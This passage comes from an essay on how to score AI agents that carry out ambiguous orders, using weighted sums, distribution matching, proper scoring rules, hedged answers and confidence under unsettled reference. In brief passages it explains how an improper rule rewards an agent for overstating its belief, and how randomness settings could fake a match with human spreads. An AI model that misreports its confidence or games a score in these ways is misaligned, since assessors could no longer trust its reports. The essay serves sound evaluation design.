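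It is better to record both the best attainable score and the fraction of it that the agent achieved. For the orange crate, these are 0.6 and 1. Evaluators then have reason to rewrite the order if the best attainable score is low, or to retrain the agent if the fraction is low.

The assessor should also avoid penalising the colour twice. If the firm wanted a red crate for a display, an orange one serves that purpose less well, so the satisfaction score should already be lower, perhaps 0.8. Multiplying by 0.6 as well would lower the mark to 0.48 for a single fault.

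### How far an act succeeds and how far it is the best act

The weighted sum measures how far an act succeeds. We could instead measure how far it is true that the act is the best one, by adding up the weights of the candidates on which no other act does better. When *w* is 0.6, the hedge gets very different scores on the two measures.

| What the agent does | Degree of success | Degree to which it is the best act |
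|---|---|---|
| Ships both crates | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ships A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ships B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ships neither | 0 | 0 |

Williams considers a rule of the second kind, on which an agent may do whatever is permissible to the highest degree. Williams thinks this one does best among the theories that revise the classical account of truth, but admits in a footnote that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty is wrong, citing the cases of the drugs and the miners.

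Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) gives numbers for a version of the drug case by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. A mild drug is certain to cure it partially (worth 40). Of two strong drugs, one would cure the patient completely (worth 50) and the other would kill the patient (worth −100), but Jill can't tell which is which. Each strong drug has an expected value of −25 and an even chance of being the best treatment. The mild drug has no chance of being the best, but Jill should obviously prescribe it.

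The rescuer who leaves both mine shafts open is also certain that some other act would be better, and is also right not to try it. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) quotes Allan Gibbard's explanation that knowing the best act in each possible situation gives us only a ranking, while a sensible choice also depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. In their example, a driver approaching a blind crossing on a country road should slow down, even though there is very probably no car coming and speeding through is very probably the best act. If the only danger were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, though the probabilities and the ranking could be the same.

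The crates case has this structure too. The degree to which the hedge is the best act is 0 whether the hedge is worth 0.99 or 0.01, so an assessor using that measure could not tell a good hedge from a nearly useless one.

Williams's test cases don't reveal the problem because a promise to bring something blue is either kept or broken. If every act either fully succeeds or fully fails, and at least one act succeeds on each sharpening, then an act is best on exactly the sharpenings where it succeeds, so the two measures agree. They can disagree when acts can partly succeed.

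Whether an agent is ignorant of a fact bears on what it should choose, not on how well it carried out the order. That answers defenders of Caprice, who will repeat that Jill and the rescuer are ignorant of a fact, whereas the agent with the crates isn't. Williams mentions a softer version that might be worth exploring, in which an act only has to be good enough. With a pass mark of 0.6, shipping both crates (the hedge) is good enough to degree 1 and shipping A is good enough to degree 0.6, which puts the hedge back in first place. With a pass mark of 0.8, the hedge scores 0 again.

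### The objection from false precision

An obvious objection to weights is that they replace one missing fact with another. Nothing settles whether "heavier" means mass or weight, and now the firm has to say whether *w* is 0.69, which makes shipping both the better choice, or 0.71, which favours shipping A. Critics of degrees of truth make the same complaint, which Williams summarises as replacing a single boundary with infinitely many. Iacona and Iaquinto concede that their proximity numbers are precise and that how these relate to ordinary language remains an open question.

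Exact weights also let a tiny bonus settle a hard choice. If the agent can't ship both and *w* is exactly 0.5, a discount on A worth 0.001 would oblige it to ship A. This is as implausible as it was for the person torn between the debt and the village emergency.

The best reply is to keep the method but give up the exact number. Nicholas Smith answers the charge about boundaries by saying that a language has no single correct interpretation but many acceptable ones, which put the boundaries in different places. Williams likewise models choice under indeterminacy on imprecise degrees of belief. An assessor can treat the weights the same way, for example by accepting every value of *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 and reporting only what holds for all of them. Shipping both crates is then definitely better than shipping either one alone. If shipping both is impossible, the small discount on A doesn't make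 A definitely better, since B still scores higher when *w* is 0.4. A discount worth more than 0.2 does. This is more believable than a rule on which any discount decides the matter, or than Caprice, on which no discount could.

Nobody has to defend 0.4 and 0.6 as the exact ends of the range, because the verdict on shipping both would be the same if it ran from 0.35 to 0.65. The assessor can even leave the range out and report only that shipping both was the best choice unless either mass or weight counts for more than seven tenths. The firm can judge whether so high a share is plausible without measuring anything.

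This doesn't help when the acceptable weights run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Smith describes another doctor, Harry, who knows what each treatment might do but has no idea how likely the outcomes are. A reliable colleague has told him that doing nothing doesn't have the highest expected value. Still, the worst outcome of doing nothing is −30, compared with −110 and −160 for the two treatments, and Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing.

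Zimmerman used Jill's case to argue that expected value is the one correct standard of what a person ought to do. Smith replies that by the same reasoning Harry's case would make avoiding the worst outcome the one correct standard, so the argument proves neither. Likewise, Jill's case doesn't prove that the weighted sum is the one correct scoring rule. It supports using the sum when the assessor has defensible weights. An assessor who has none can use the lowest-score rule, which doesn't need them.

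## Distributional scoring: matching a spread of interpretations

An assessor who can't defend any particular weighting of the readings could ask a hundred people what "heavier" means in the order. If 50 say mass and 50 say weight, the target spread is 50/50, and a distributional rule scores the agent by how closely its own spread matches that target. The agent's spread is either how often it acts on each reading over many orders, or the proportions it states when asked how people read the order.

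To compare two spreads, we can add up the share they have in common. If the agent goes by mass in every order and 60 percent of people say mass, the overlap is 0.6. (Statisticians usually report 1 minus this figure, which they call the total variation distance.)

| What the agent does over ten orders | Overlap with a 50/50 target | Overlap with a 60/40 target |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between A and B | 1 | 0.9 |
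| Ships A six times and B four times | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ships A every time | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ships B every time | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ships both every time | 0 | 0 |
| Ships neither | 0 | 0 |

With a 50/50 target, an agent that alternates between the two meanings gets full marks, and one that commits to either gets half. Shipping both scores the same as shipping neither, because nobody gave "both" as the meaning of the word. The assessor could instead ask people what they would ship, but an agent that always shipped both would then score only the share of people who would do the same. Shipping both does 0.2 better than alternating on mass and on weight, so a 50/50 target gives the higher score to the action that is worse on every candidate meaning.

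### Proper scoring rules

If the agent states proportions instead of acting them out, the assessor can treat its statement as a forecast. Suppose the agent says that a share *p* of people read "heavier" as mass. The assessor then picks one person at random and asks. Two standard rules score the forecast against that person's answer:

- The Brier score is (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the person says mass and 0 if the person says weight. Lower is better.
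- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the share that the agent gave to the person's answer. Higher is better.

Forecasting sites use both. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgement Open uses the first and Metaculus uses the second.

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. If the true share is *q* and the agent states *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The agent can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. With *q* at 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, stating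 0.5 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.40. The logarithmic score penalizes certainty much more heavily, because an agent that states 1 gets minus infinity if even one person says weight.

The rule becomes improper if the penalty is the distance between *p* and *x*, without the square. With *q* at 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 − 0.2*p*, which is 0.48 for the honest answer of 0.6 and 0.40 for an answer of 1. An agent that believes 60 percent of people mean mass therefore does best by claiming that all of them do. Ziegel's lecture *Proper scoring rules* credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with showing in 1950 that, for yes-or-no outcomes, nobody can lower their expected penalty under the squared version by misreporting their belief.

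When forecasters say that proper rules discourage hedging, they mean reporting a forecast that differs from one's real belief. Shipping both crates isn't hedging in that sense. A proper rule also doesn't reward alternating by itself. If we read each shipment of A as a forecast that everyone means mass, and each shipment of B as the reverse, every order has an expected Brier score of 0.5 against a 50/50 target, whether the agent alternates or not. Alternating gets a perfect score only if the assessor calculates the proportions over the whole run before scoring.

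### What matching costs

Suppose each order comes from a random member of a population in which 60 percent mean mass and 40 percent mean weight, and the agent can't tell who sent it. The arithmetic is the same as for the weighted sum with *w* at 0.6. An agent that matches the population agrees with the sender in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of cases, while one that always goes by mass agrees in 60 percent. If the majority share is *q*, matching lowers agreement by (1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1). This loss is zero when the population is evenly split or unanimous, and largest when the majority share is 75 percent, where matching lowers agreement from 75 to 62.5 percent.

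Scoring agents by these rates of agreement applies the same improper rule as before. The penalties of 0.48 and 0.40 were the chances of disagreeing with a random person, so an assessor who rewards agreement will push every agent towards the majority reading. If the assessor wants both a good choice and an honest account of how people are divided, the agent should ship A and separately report that about 40 percent of people would have wanted B.

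Matching also ignores which sender gets which interpretation. Suppose that out of 100 senders, 60 meant mass and 40 meant weight. The agent goes by mass for all 40 who meant weight and for 20 who meant mass, and by weight for the other 40. Its spread is exactly 60/40, but it has agreed with only 20 people. If it could find out what each sender meant, it could agree with all 100 and have the same spread.

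This calculation assumes that every sender had a hidden referent in mind, so it doesn't apply directly to the freight firm's order.

Still, matching the spread is the right aim when somebody wants to know the spread itself. A firm might use a model to predict how customers will read a new order form, or to find items that people will dispute so that it can check them by hand. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) deals with the second use, and one of its tests is whether a model is more uncertain about items that divide people more. That test is not enough by itself, because a model that predicts 80 percent of people will choose a label when only 20 percent do has the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority.

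Matching can also be fair. If six of the freight firm's ten partners have come to want the crate with more mass and the other four the crate with more weight, they might agree to split the orders six to four. They would do this because each partner deserves a turn, which has nothing to do with what "heavier" refers to.

### Measuring the two spreads

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which adjusts AI judges to reproduce human judgement distributions, notes that the spread in a finite set of annotations may differ from the population's. With a small panel, the difference can be large. If 60 percent of a population mean mass and the rest mean weight, a random panel of ten will match that split only about a quarter of the time, and about one panel in six will have a majority for weight.

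The agent's spread may be noise. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 AI judges rate the quality of written responses and repeated each rating ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and others did so 40 to 50 percent of the time. An equally inconsistent agent could alternate between the crates without distinguishing the two readings of "heavier", and it would still get a perfect score against a 50/50 target. Its developers could also produce the match deliberately by adjusting the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

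In recent comparisons, models only partly reproduced the spread of human judgments. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared models with people on whether a text or a picture supports a given statement. Every model came closer to the human spread for text than for pictures. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that other recent work on AI annotators also found partial agreement that varied by model.

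Training on human spreads seems to help. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected new human labels for images of digits, including some from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Models trained on the human spreads were uncertain about the same images as people were, while models trained on artificial spreads were not. They separated this benefit from the benefit of correcting wrong labels, since the two are easy to confuse.

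### One split, several populations

A poll that makes each person name one meaning discards information before anyone compares spreads. Guerdan and colleagues, whose study of AI judges came up earlier, contrast this forced choice with asking people to select every option they find reasonable, which they call a response set. In their model, three things shape the answers to a forced choice:

1. People interpret the task differently, so on careful reflection they would accept different sets of options.
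2. People make mistakes, such as overlooking an option that they would accept.
3. People who accept several options have to pick one, and they may pick some options more often than others.

As a formula, *O* = *F*(*Eθ*). Here *θ* gives the share of people who would accept each set of options, *E* gives the chances of each mistake, and *F* gives the chances that somebody who accepts a set picks each option in it. The poll records only *O*. Four quite different populations can all split 60/40 on what "heavier" means:

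| Population of 100 | Forced choice (mass/weight) | Would accept mass | Would accept weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 accept only mass and 40 accept only weight | 60/40 | 60 | 40 |
| All accept both, and 60 happen to pick mass | 60/40 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 accept only mass, 10 accept only weight, and 60 accept both and pick evenly | 60/40 | 90 | 70 |
| 80 accept only mass and 20 accept only weight, but a third of each group picks the wrong option by mistake | 60/40 | 80 | 20 |

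In the second population, all 100 people accept what an agent that always ships B does, yet the agent's overlap with the target is only 0.4. A larger poll wouldn't reveal the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when nobody makes mistakes, forced choices show what people would accept only if the poll offers a separate option for every possible set of acceptable answers. For the crates, the poll would need to add the option "either would do".

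The same problem can make the wrong AI judge look better. In one of their examples, 40 percent of people accept only the first option, 50 percent accept only the second, and 10 percent accept both and pick the second, so the forced choices split 40/60. One judge accepts only the second option 60 percent of the time, and otherwise accepts both and picks the first. Its forced choices match the human ones exactly, even though it always accepts the second option, which only 60 percent of people accept. Another judge accepts each set of options exactly as often as people do, but picks the first when it accepts both. Its forced choices split 50/50, so comparing forced choices ranks it below the first judge.

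To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate 200 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. They measured success by how often a model and the human raters would make the same decision to allow or suppress a comment. The raters' decision was to suppress a comment if at least half of them would accept the label "toxic".

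The human ratings were forced choices, so the study had to assume how many people who didn't choose "toxic" would have accepted it as well. It calls this share β. Suppose 30 percent of raters call a comment toxic. If β is 0, the comment stays up. If β is 0.3, another 21 percent would accept the label, which makes 51 percent, and the comment comes down. The better of two models therefore depends on β:

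| β | Same decision as people: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Same decision as people: Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The standard method picks the model that most often agrees with the majority of forced choices, which was Sonnet at every value of β. When β is 0.3, choosing Sonnet is about 34 percent worse than choosing Mistral Small.

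Comparing whole spreads did not reliably solve the problem. A common measure, which ranks judges as the logarithmic score does, ranked Mistral Small first at every value of β, including 0, where its decisions matched people's on only 6 percent of comments. A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score, but when two forecasts are both flawed, the one that scores better need not lead to better decisions. The study recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two spreads symmetrically.

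The value of β is the weak point. Nobody asked the original raters what else they would have accepted. The main evidence for 0.3 is that Sonnet and Mistral Small produced β values of 0.32 and 0.44 when they rated the comments both ways, but the other three models produced values between 0.04 and 0.11. The 34 percent figure therefore shows what could go wrong under a plausible assumption about β.

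The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), reports a broader test and a slightly smaller maximum difference. Across nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, the standard method selected judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected by the paper's own method. In an example from the guide to the project's code, forced-choice ratings ranked the best judge fourth. According to the guide, about 100 items rated with both forced choices and response sets are enough to estimate response sets for an existing collection of forced choices, which would replace the assumed β with a measured one.

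Other work suggests that the format of the question changes what AI judges report. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) asked models to find test items whose official answer native speakers don't support. On a set of French sentence pairs, models that had to choose the better sentence found 38 to 46 percent of these items. Models that rated each sentence separately found 68 to 75 percent, though with more false alarms. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) finds that evaluations in that field still reduce human ratings to one correct label.

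### Is a spread of opinion evidence about reference?

Suppose a perfect poll finds that 60 percent of people accept only mass and 40 percent accept only weight. This doesn't necessarily mean that "heavier" refers 60 percent to mass, even though usage largely determines what a word refers to and the court in the fish-oil case relied on ordinary speech.

But a poll about an order mostly collects opinions about what somebody else's word means, and people can be divided over a question that has an answer. Readers might split evenly over whether a handwritten digit is a 4 or a 9, even though the person who wrote it knew which it was. People can also disagree when every word is clear. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people rated how likely various conclusions were, and their ratings varied most for conclusions of middling likelihood. This variation doesn't imply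 that the conclusions had no definite meaning.

People can also agree when no fact makes them right. Brandom's isolated mathematicians write "/" for one of the two square roots of −1. If we asked a hundred of our own mathematicians to translate it, all of them might say *i*, because *i* comes to mind before −*i*. The spread would be 100/0, but nothing would make *i* the correct translation.

Even when a question has a correct answer, the share of votes for an answer can differ from the probability that it is correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that a 60 percent share means a 60 percent chance of being right only if, among all questions with that split of votes, the leading answer is right 60 percent of the time. In one example, the leading answer has 80 percent of the votes on each of 20 questions but is right on only 15, or 75 percent. When a term's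 reference is divided, there are no correct answers to count, so we can't check the 60 percent against anything.

Response sets are better evidence because somebody who accepts both mass and weight has at least noticed that both fit. But they don't distinguish divided reference from unconveyed reference. One person may accept both because either crate would do, while another accepts both because the dispatcher must have meant one but they can't tell which. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a forerunner of the study of AI judges, similarly distinguishes instructions that use a poorly defined concept from those that lack the context to reveal the speaker's intent.

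The spread also depends on whose opinions the assessor collects. Scientists and fishermen would have given the court different spreads for "fish". For a private order, the relevant people are those who give and carry out the firm's orders, and a poll of the general public is weak evidence of their views. When the public is the principal, as with a ballot measure, its opinions show what the principals now want, even if they don't show what the wording meant.

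An assessor with response sets doesn't need the agent to match anything. Guerdan and colleagues count an option as acceptable when the share of people who accept it reaches a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of one half, shipping A passes in all four populations above, and shipping B passes in the second and third. The cutoff is a policy decision, so the assessor should fix it in advance, like the weights in a weighted sum.

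## Scoring hedged answers and stated confidence

A firm may want its agent to say what "heavier" means before anything leaves the warehouse. An agent that isn't sure can list several possible meanings or say how confident it is in each.

### Answers that name several options

Suppose for now that the dispatcher meant weight, so there is a hidden correct answer, and the agent replies "mass or weight". This reply is less useful than "weight" but better than "mass". The usual score for such replies is discounted accuracy, which gives an answer that names *k* options 1/*k* if the true option is among them and 0 otherwise. "Mass or weight" therefore gets 1/2, and "mass, weight or volume" gets 1/3.

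Discounted accuracy comes from research on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, built two classifiers that combine many simple models and need starting assumptions about how much to trust each one. If the most probable class changes with those assumptions, the classifier returns every class that no other class beats under all of the assumptions, which is the maximality rule again. Across 40 data sets, the better classifier returned more than one class in about 1 percent of cases. It usually returned two, and 95 percent of these pairs contained the true class. An ordinary version that had to return a single class was right in 47 percent of the same cases. Discounted accuracy gives a correct pair half a mark, so the pairs averaged about 0.475 and the single answers 0.47.

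The problem with discounted accuracy is that it gives no credit for admitting ignorance instead of guessing. Suppose two doctors have to say whether patients are healthy or diseased. Doctor random tosses a coin, while doctor vacuous admits ignorance by always answering "healthy or diseased". Each averages 1/2. If the hospital earns money in proportion to the score, both doctors bring in the same average income, but only doctor random's varies. A manager who dislikes risk should therefore prefer doctor vacuous.

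The fix is to raise the score for a correct pair from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.65 and 0.8. A correct single answer still gets 1 and a wrong answer still gets 0. For longer answers, Corani and Antonucci use a curve through these points. The lower curve is 1.6*x* − 0.6*x*² and the upper one is 2.2*x* − 1.2*x*², where *x* is the discounted accuracy (a footnote in the paper swaps the two labels). A correct answer with three options then gets 0.47 or 0.60 instead of 0.33. The classifier's pairs would average about 0.62 or 0.76, well above the 0.47 average for single answers.

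The value of a pair also determines when an agent should hedge. If one of two options must be true, naming both always earns the value of a pair, while naming the more likely one earns, on average, the agent's confidence in it. If a pair is worth 0.65, the agent should name both whenever its confidence in the more likely option is below 65 percent. If a pair is worth 0.5, the agent never gains by naming both.

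Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, derive a score of this kind from a set of assumptions. The score has an objective part and a part that depends on how much the decision-maker dislikes variable results. Dislike of variation is a rather weak reason for the repair, because a large hospital has little variation to worry about. Over 10,000 patients, doctor random's average will very probably fall between 0.49 and 0.51. A better reason to prefer doctor vacuous is that an admission of ignorance, unlike a confident guess, prompts somebody to order another test. On this view, the value of "mass or weight" depends on what the firm can do next, and is higher if somebody can still telephone the dispatcher than if the rocket leaves in five minutes.

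### What a correct pair is worth

Which agent comes first can depend on the exact value given to a hedged answer. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (Corani and Mignatti, 2014) compared three cautious methods of predicting where Alpine marmots dig their burrows. The method that hedged least came first when a two-option answer that included the correct one was worth 0.65, but the method that hedged most came first when such an answer was worth 0.8, except with very small training sets.

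Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose finding the value by asking the person who will use the answers. They give a correct answer with *k* options a score of (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)/*k*)/*k*, where *θ* lies between 1 and 3. A correct pair is worth (*θ* + 1)/4, which is 0.5 when *θ* is 1 and a full mark when *θ* is 3. The values 0.65 and 0.8 correspond to *θ* = 1.6 and *θ* = 2.2.

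Few people could state their own *θ*, so the procedure estimates it from the user's choices between two classifiers, one of which hedges more. It starts at the midpoint, where *θ* is 2 and a correct pair is worth 0.75, and looks for examples on which the two classifiers would tie at that value. For instance, if one classifier gives a correct single answer in 80 percent of the examples, and the other gives a correct single answer in 65 percent and a correct pair in 20 percent, both score 0.80. A user who prefers the second classifier must value a pair at more than 0.75, so *θ* is above 2. Each later comparison tests the midpoint of the remaining range.

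In trials on six data sets, no comparison needed more than 12 examples. The trials simulated a user with a fixed *θ*, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on real people, whose answers may be less consistent. Lopes de Souza and colleagues also point out that some preferences don't fit the formula. It gives every wrong answer zero, but a user may prefer the longer of two wrong answers because its length is a warning not to rely on it.

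Another limitation is that the formula depends only on how many options an answer contains. If the true class is "car", an answer that names three vehicles may be more helpful than "car or cat". *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving wrong options partial credit. Its example is a drone that inspects farms for plant diseases and calls in an expert. If each expert covers one type of plant, a wrong diagnosis may still bring the right expert. The score is the total credit for all the options in the answer, multiplied by the same factor as before, (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)/*k*)/*k*.

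Partial credit limits how generous the assessor can be to pairs. Suppose an answer names the true option and one that deserves half credit, for a total credit of 1.5. If an ordinary correct pair is worth 0.65, the answer scores 0.975. If an ordinary pair is worth 0.8, it scores 1.2, which is more than the agent would get for naming the true option alone. Tran and colleagues show how to calculate the highest *θ* that avoids this. Below that limit, raising *θ* can add options to the agent's best answer but never removes one.

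Partial credit would help the freight firm handle the different definitions of "weight". If the dispatcher meant the force a scale registers and the agent answers "the pull of gravity", the answer is wrong but leads to the right crate.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea beyond lists of options. Its framework compares classifiers that give single answers, probabilities or sets of probabilities, and again lets the user set the trade-off between accuracy and precision.

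### When several options are right

All of these scores assume that exactly one option is true. If "heavier" has divided reference, "mass and weight" correctly states what it refers to but still loses marks. An assessor who records only weight as true gives this answer 1/2. If the assessor records both as true, the answer still gets 1/2 because it names two options, while "mass" alone now gets 1. The repair only raises the complete answer's score to between 0.65 and 0.8. Giving pairs full marks would remove the penalty, but then an agent would always name two options when answering ordinary questions.

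An agent may list several referents for two reasons. If there is a hidden correct answer, an agent that replies "mass or weight" is unsure which it is. If the reference is divided, both words belong in the answer even when the agent has no doubt. To score the second kind of list, the assessor should ask for every referent that fits the word at least as well as its rivals do, and compare the reply with the set of candidates.

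The replacement suggested here uses an old statistical ratio, the Jaccard coefficient, but it is not a published rule for this problem. A suitable score should give full marks only for the exact set of candidates, deduct marks for leaving out a candidate or adding something that isn't one, and match discounted accuracy when there is only one candidate.

We could take the share of the answer that is correct, but then "mass" would get full marks. We could take the share of the candidates that the answer covers, but then an agent could get full marks by listing every quantity in a physics textbook. Dividing the overlap by the union avoids both problems:

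overlap score = (number of candidates in the answer) ÷ (number of different items in the answer and the candidate set together)

| Answer | Discounted accuracy, only weight recorded as true | Discounted accuracy, both recorded as true | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mass and weight | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Mass and price | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Mass, weight, volume and price | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
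| Price | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If weight is the only candidate, a correct answer with *k* options has an overlap of 1 and a union of *k*, so it scores 1/*k*, as it would under discounted accuracy. The assessor can therefore use one formula for both kinds of question, and the agent doesn't need to know which kind it faces.

The earlier agent was 70 percent confident of divided reference, 20 percent of mass alone and 10 percent of weight alone. Its expected score is 0.55 for answering "mass", 0.45 for "weight" and 0.85 for "mass and weight". In general, if these are the only possibilities, naming both is best unless the agent is more than 50 percent confident of mass alone or more than 50 percent confident of weight alone. The agent therefore has no reason to name a single meaning when it believes the word has two.

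An assessor who agrees that pairs should score higher can use a related formula, the F1 score, which divides twice the overlap by the combined length of the two lists. When one option is true, it gives a correct pair 2/3, and Corani and Antonucci note that it always falls between their two curves. With two candidates, however, it also gives "mass" 2/3 instead of 1/2. That is harder to defend, since an agent that knows both candidates and names only one isn't expressing any doubt that the score should reward. The plain ratio seems better when the reference is known to be divided.

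The overlap score depends on how finely the assessor divides the candidates. If the list separates the three definitions of weight, there are four candidates, and "mass and the pull of gravity" scores only 2/4. A sensible remedy is to count definitions as one candidate if they pick out the same crate in every order the firm is likely to give. This also keeps the score from rewarding agents for distinctions that make no difference to the firm.

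### Confidence in an unsettled claim

A list doesn't show how sure the agent is, so the assessor might ask the agent how confident it is that A is the heavier crate. If there is a hidden referent, the Brier score compares the reply with 1 or 0. If the reference is divided, the assessor first has to decide what a perfect reply would be.

Joyce's argument about accuracy, which came up in the discussion of negative dominance, assumes that every claim is either true or false. Williams (2012), in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, generalises it to claims that may be neither. The argument then runs as follows:

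1. List the ways things could be, and mark each claim as true, false or unsettled in each of them.
2. For each of these statuses, decide how confident somebody who knew everything would be in a claim that has it. This is 1 for truth and 0 for falsity.
3. Measure how inaccurate an agent's confidence is by its distance from these ideal numbers, for example by adding up the squared differences.
4. If the agent's numbers are not a weighted average of the ideal ones, some other set of numbers is closer to the ideal whichever way things are. The agent's numbers are therefore flawed.

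Step 2 leaves open the ideal confidence in an unsettled claim. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, suggests that it might be one half, zero or one. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, connects each number with a view of what it is to be unsettled. Suppose the agent knows that "heavier" is divided between mass and weight, and that mass has a share of 0.6. Its confidence should then be:

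| How an unsettled claim counts | "A is heavier" | "A is not heavier" |
|---|---|---|
| As untrue | 0 | 0 |
| As true to a degree | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| As both true and false | 1 | 1 |

A bookmaker faces the same choice when a race has no clear winner. The bookmaker can pay nobody, pay everyone in part or pay everyone in full, and the fair price of a ticket depends on which. Williams reports that the betting version of the argument also generalises. An agent whose numbers are not a weighted average of the ideal numbers will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

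If unsettled claims count as untrue, the argument leads to Field's model of belief. On that model, the agent with the 70, 20 and 10 percent chances has a confidence of 0.2 that A is heavier, 0.1 that B is heavier (which here means that A is not), and 1 that one of them is heavier.

Now suppose an overconfident agent gives 0.8 to A and 0.6 to B. No weighted average of the ideal numbers adds up to more than 1, so some other pair of numbers must do better in every case. One such pair is 0.6 and 0.4:

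| How things are | Ideal confidence in A and B | Inaccuracy of 0.8 and 0.6 | Inaccuracy of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heavier" means mass | 1 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| "Heavier" means weight | 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The reference is divided | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The agent could see that its numbers were bad without knowing which row was correct, so an assessor who doesn't know either can still use this kind of criticism.

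If two claims can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Confidence of 0.2 in "A is heavier", 0.1 in "B is heavier" and 1 in "A or B is heavier" breaks this law. Such numbers instead form a Dempster–Shafer belief function. We divide a total of 1 among bodies of evidence, and confidence in a claim is the sum of the shares held by evidence that settles it as true. Here, a share of 0.2 supports mass, 0.1 supports weight and 0.7 supports only the claim that one or the other crate is heavier. All three shares support the "or" claim, so it gets 1, but only the first supports "A is heavier". A belief function obeys a weaker law, by which confidence that at least one of two claims is true can't be less than the confidence in the first plus the confidence in the second, minus the confidence in both.

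Williams cites a proof that, when truth is supertruth, the weighted averages of the ideal numbers are exactly these belief functions. Bradley gives the full proof for languages that can express only finitely many different things, and shows that it doesn't require classical logic on each sharpening.

If truth comes in degrees, the agent's confidence in a claim should match the claim's degree of truth. When *w* is 0.6, the agent that is only 70 percent sure of the division should have a confidence of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.62 in "A is heavier" and 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.38 in its denial. These add up to 1, like ordinary probabilities.

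The accuracy argument can't settle which of these standards the assessor should adopt. An agent that is perfect by one has an inaccuracy of 0.52 by the other, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Counting unsettled claims as untrue has a practical advantage, because it distinguishes an agent that knows there is no answer (0 and 0) from one that thinks there is an answer but doesn't know it (0.6 and 0.4). If truth comes in degrees, both agents might say 0.6 and 0.4. But an assessor who counts unsettled claims as untrue must ask about the denial as well as the claim, because an agent that is certain B is heavier will also give 0 to "A is heavier".

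Some philosophers reject the question in step 2. Williams reports that Tim Maudlin uses a logic with a status between truth and falsity but denies that this status gives any guidance about what to believe. If Maudlin is right, there is no ideal level of confidence in an unsettled claim, so the agent's confidence can't be measured against one.

We can also avoid the question by scoring the agent separately on each sharpening, where "A is heavier" is either true or false. A confidence of 0.5 then has a Brier penalty of 0.25 on both mass and weight, while a confidence of 0 has a penalty of 1 on mass and none on weight. The assessor still faces the earlier problem of combining scores across candidates. Judging each reply by its worst penalty favours a confidence of 0.5, while averaging the penalties with a share of *w* for mass favours a confidence of *w*.

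### Forecasts that give a range

Other supervaluationists would have the agent give a range instead of an exact number. A range is also natural for some questions that do have an answer, when the agent has too little evidence for a single probability. For example, it may say there is a 50 to 70 percent chance that the dispatcher will say "mass" when somebody asks next week.

An assessor who wants honest ranges needs a rule under which agents do best by reporting the range they believe. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no ordinary scoring rule can do this. They call a rule proper if, for every probability in the agent's range, the honest report's expected score is at least as high as any other report's, and strictly proper if it is also higher for at least one of those probabilities. The only proper ordinary rules give every report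 the same score, so none is strictly proper.

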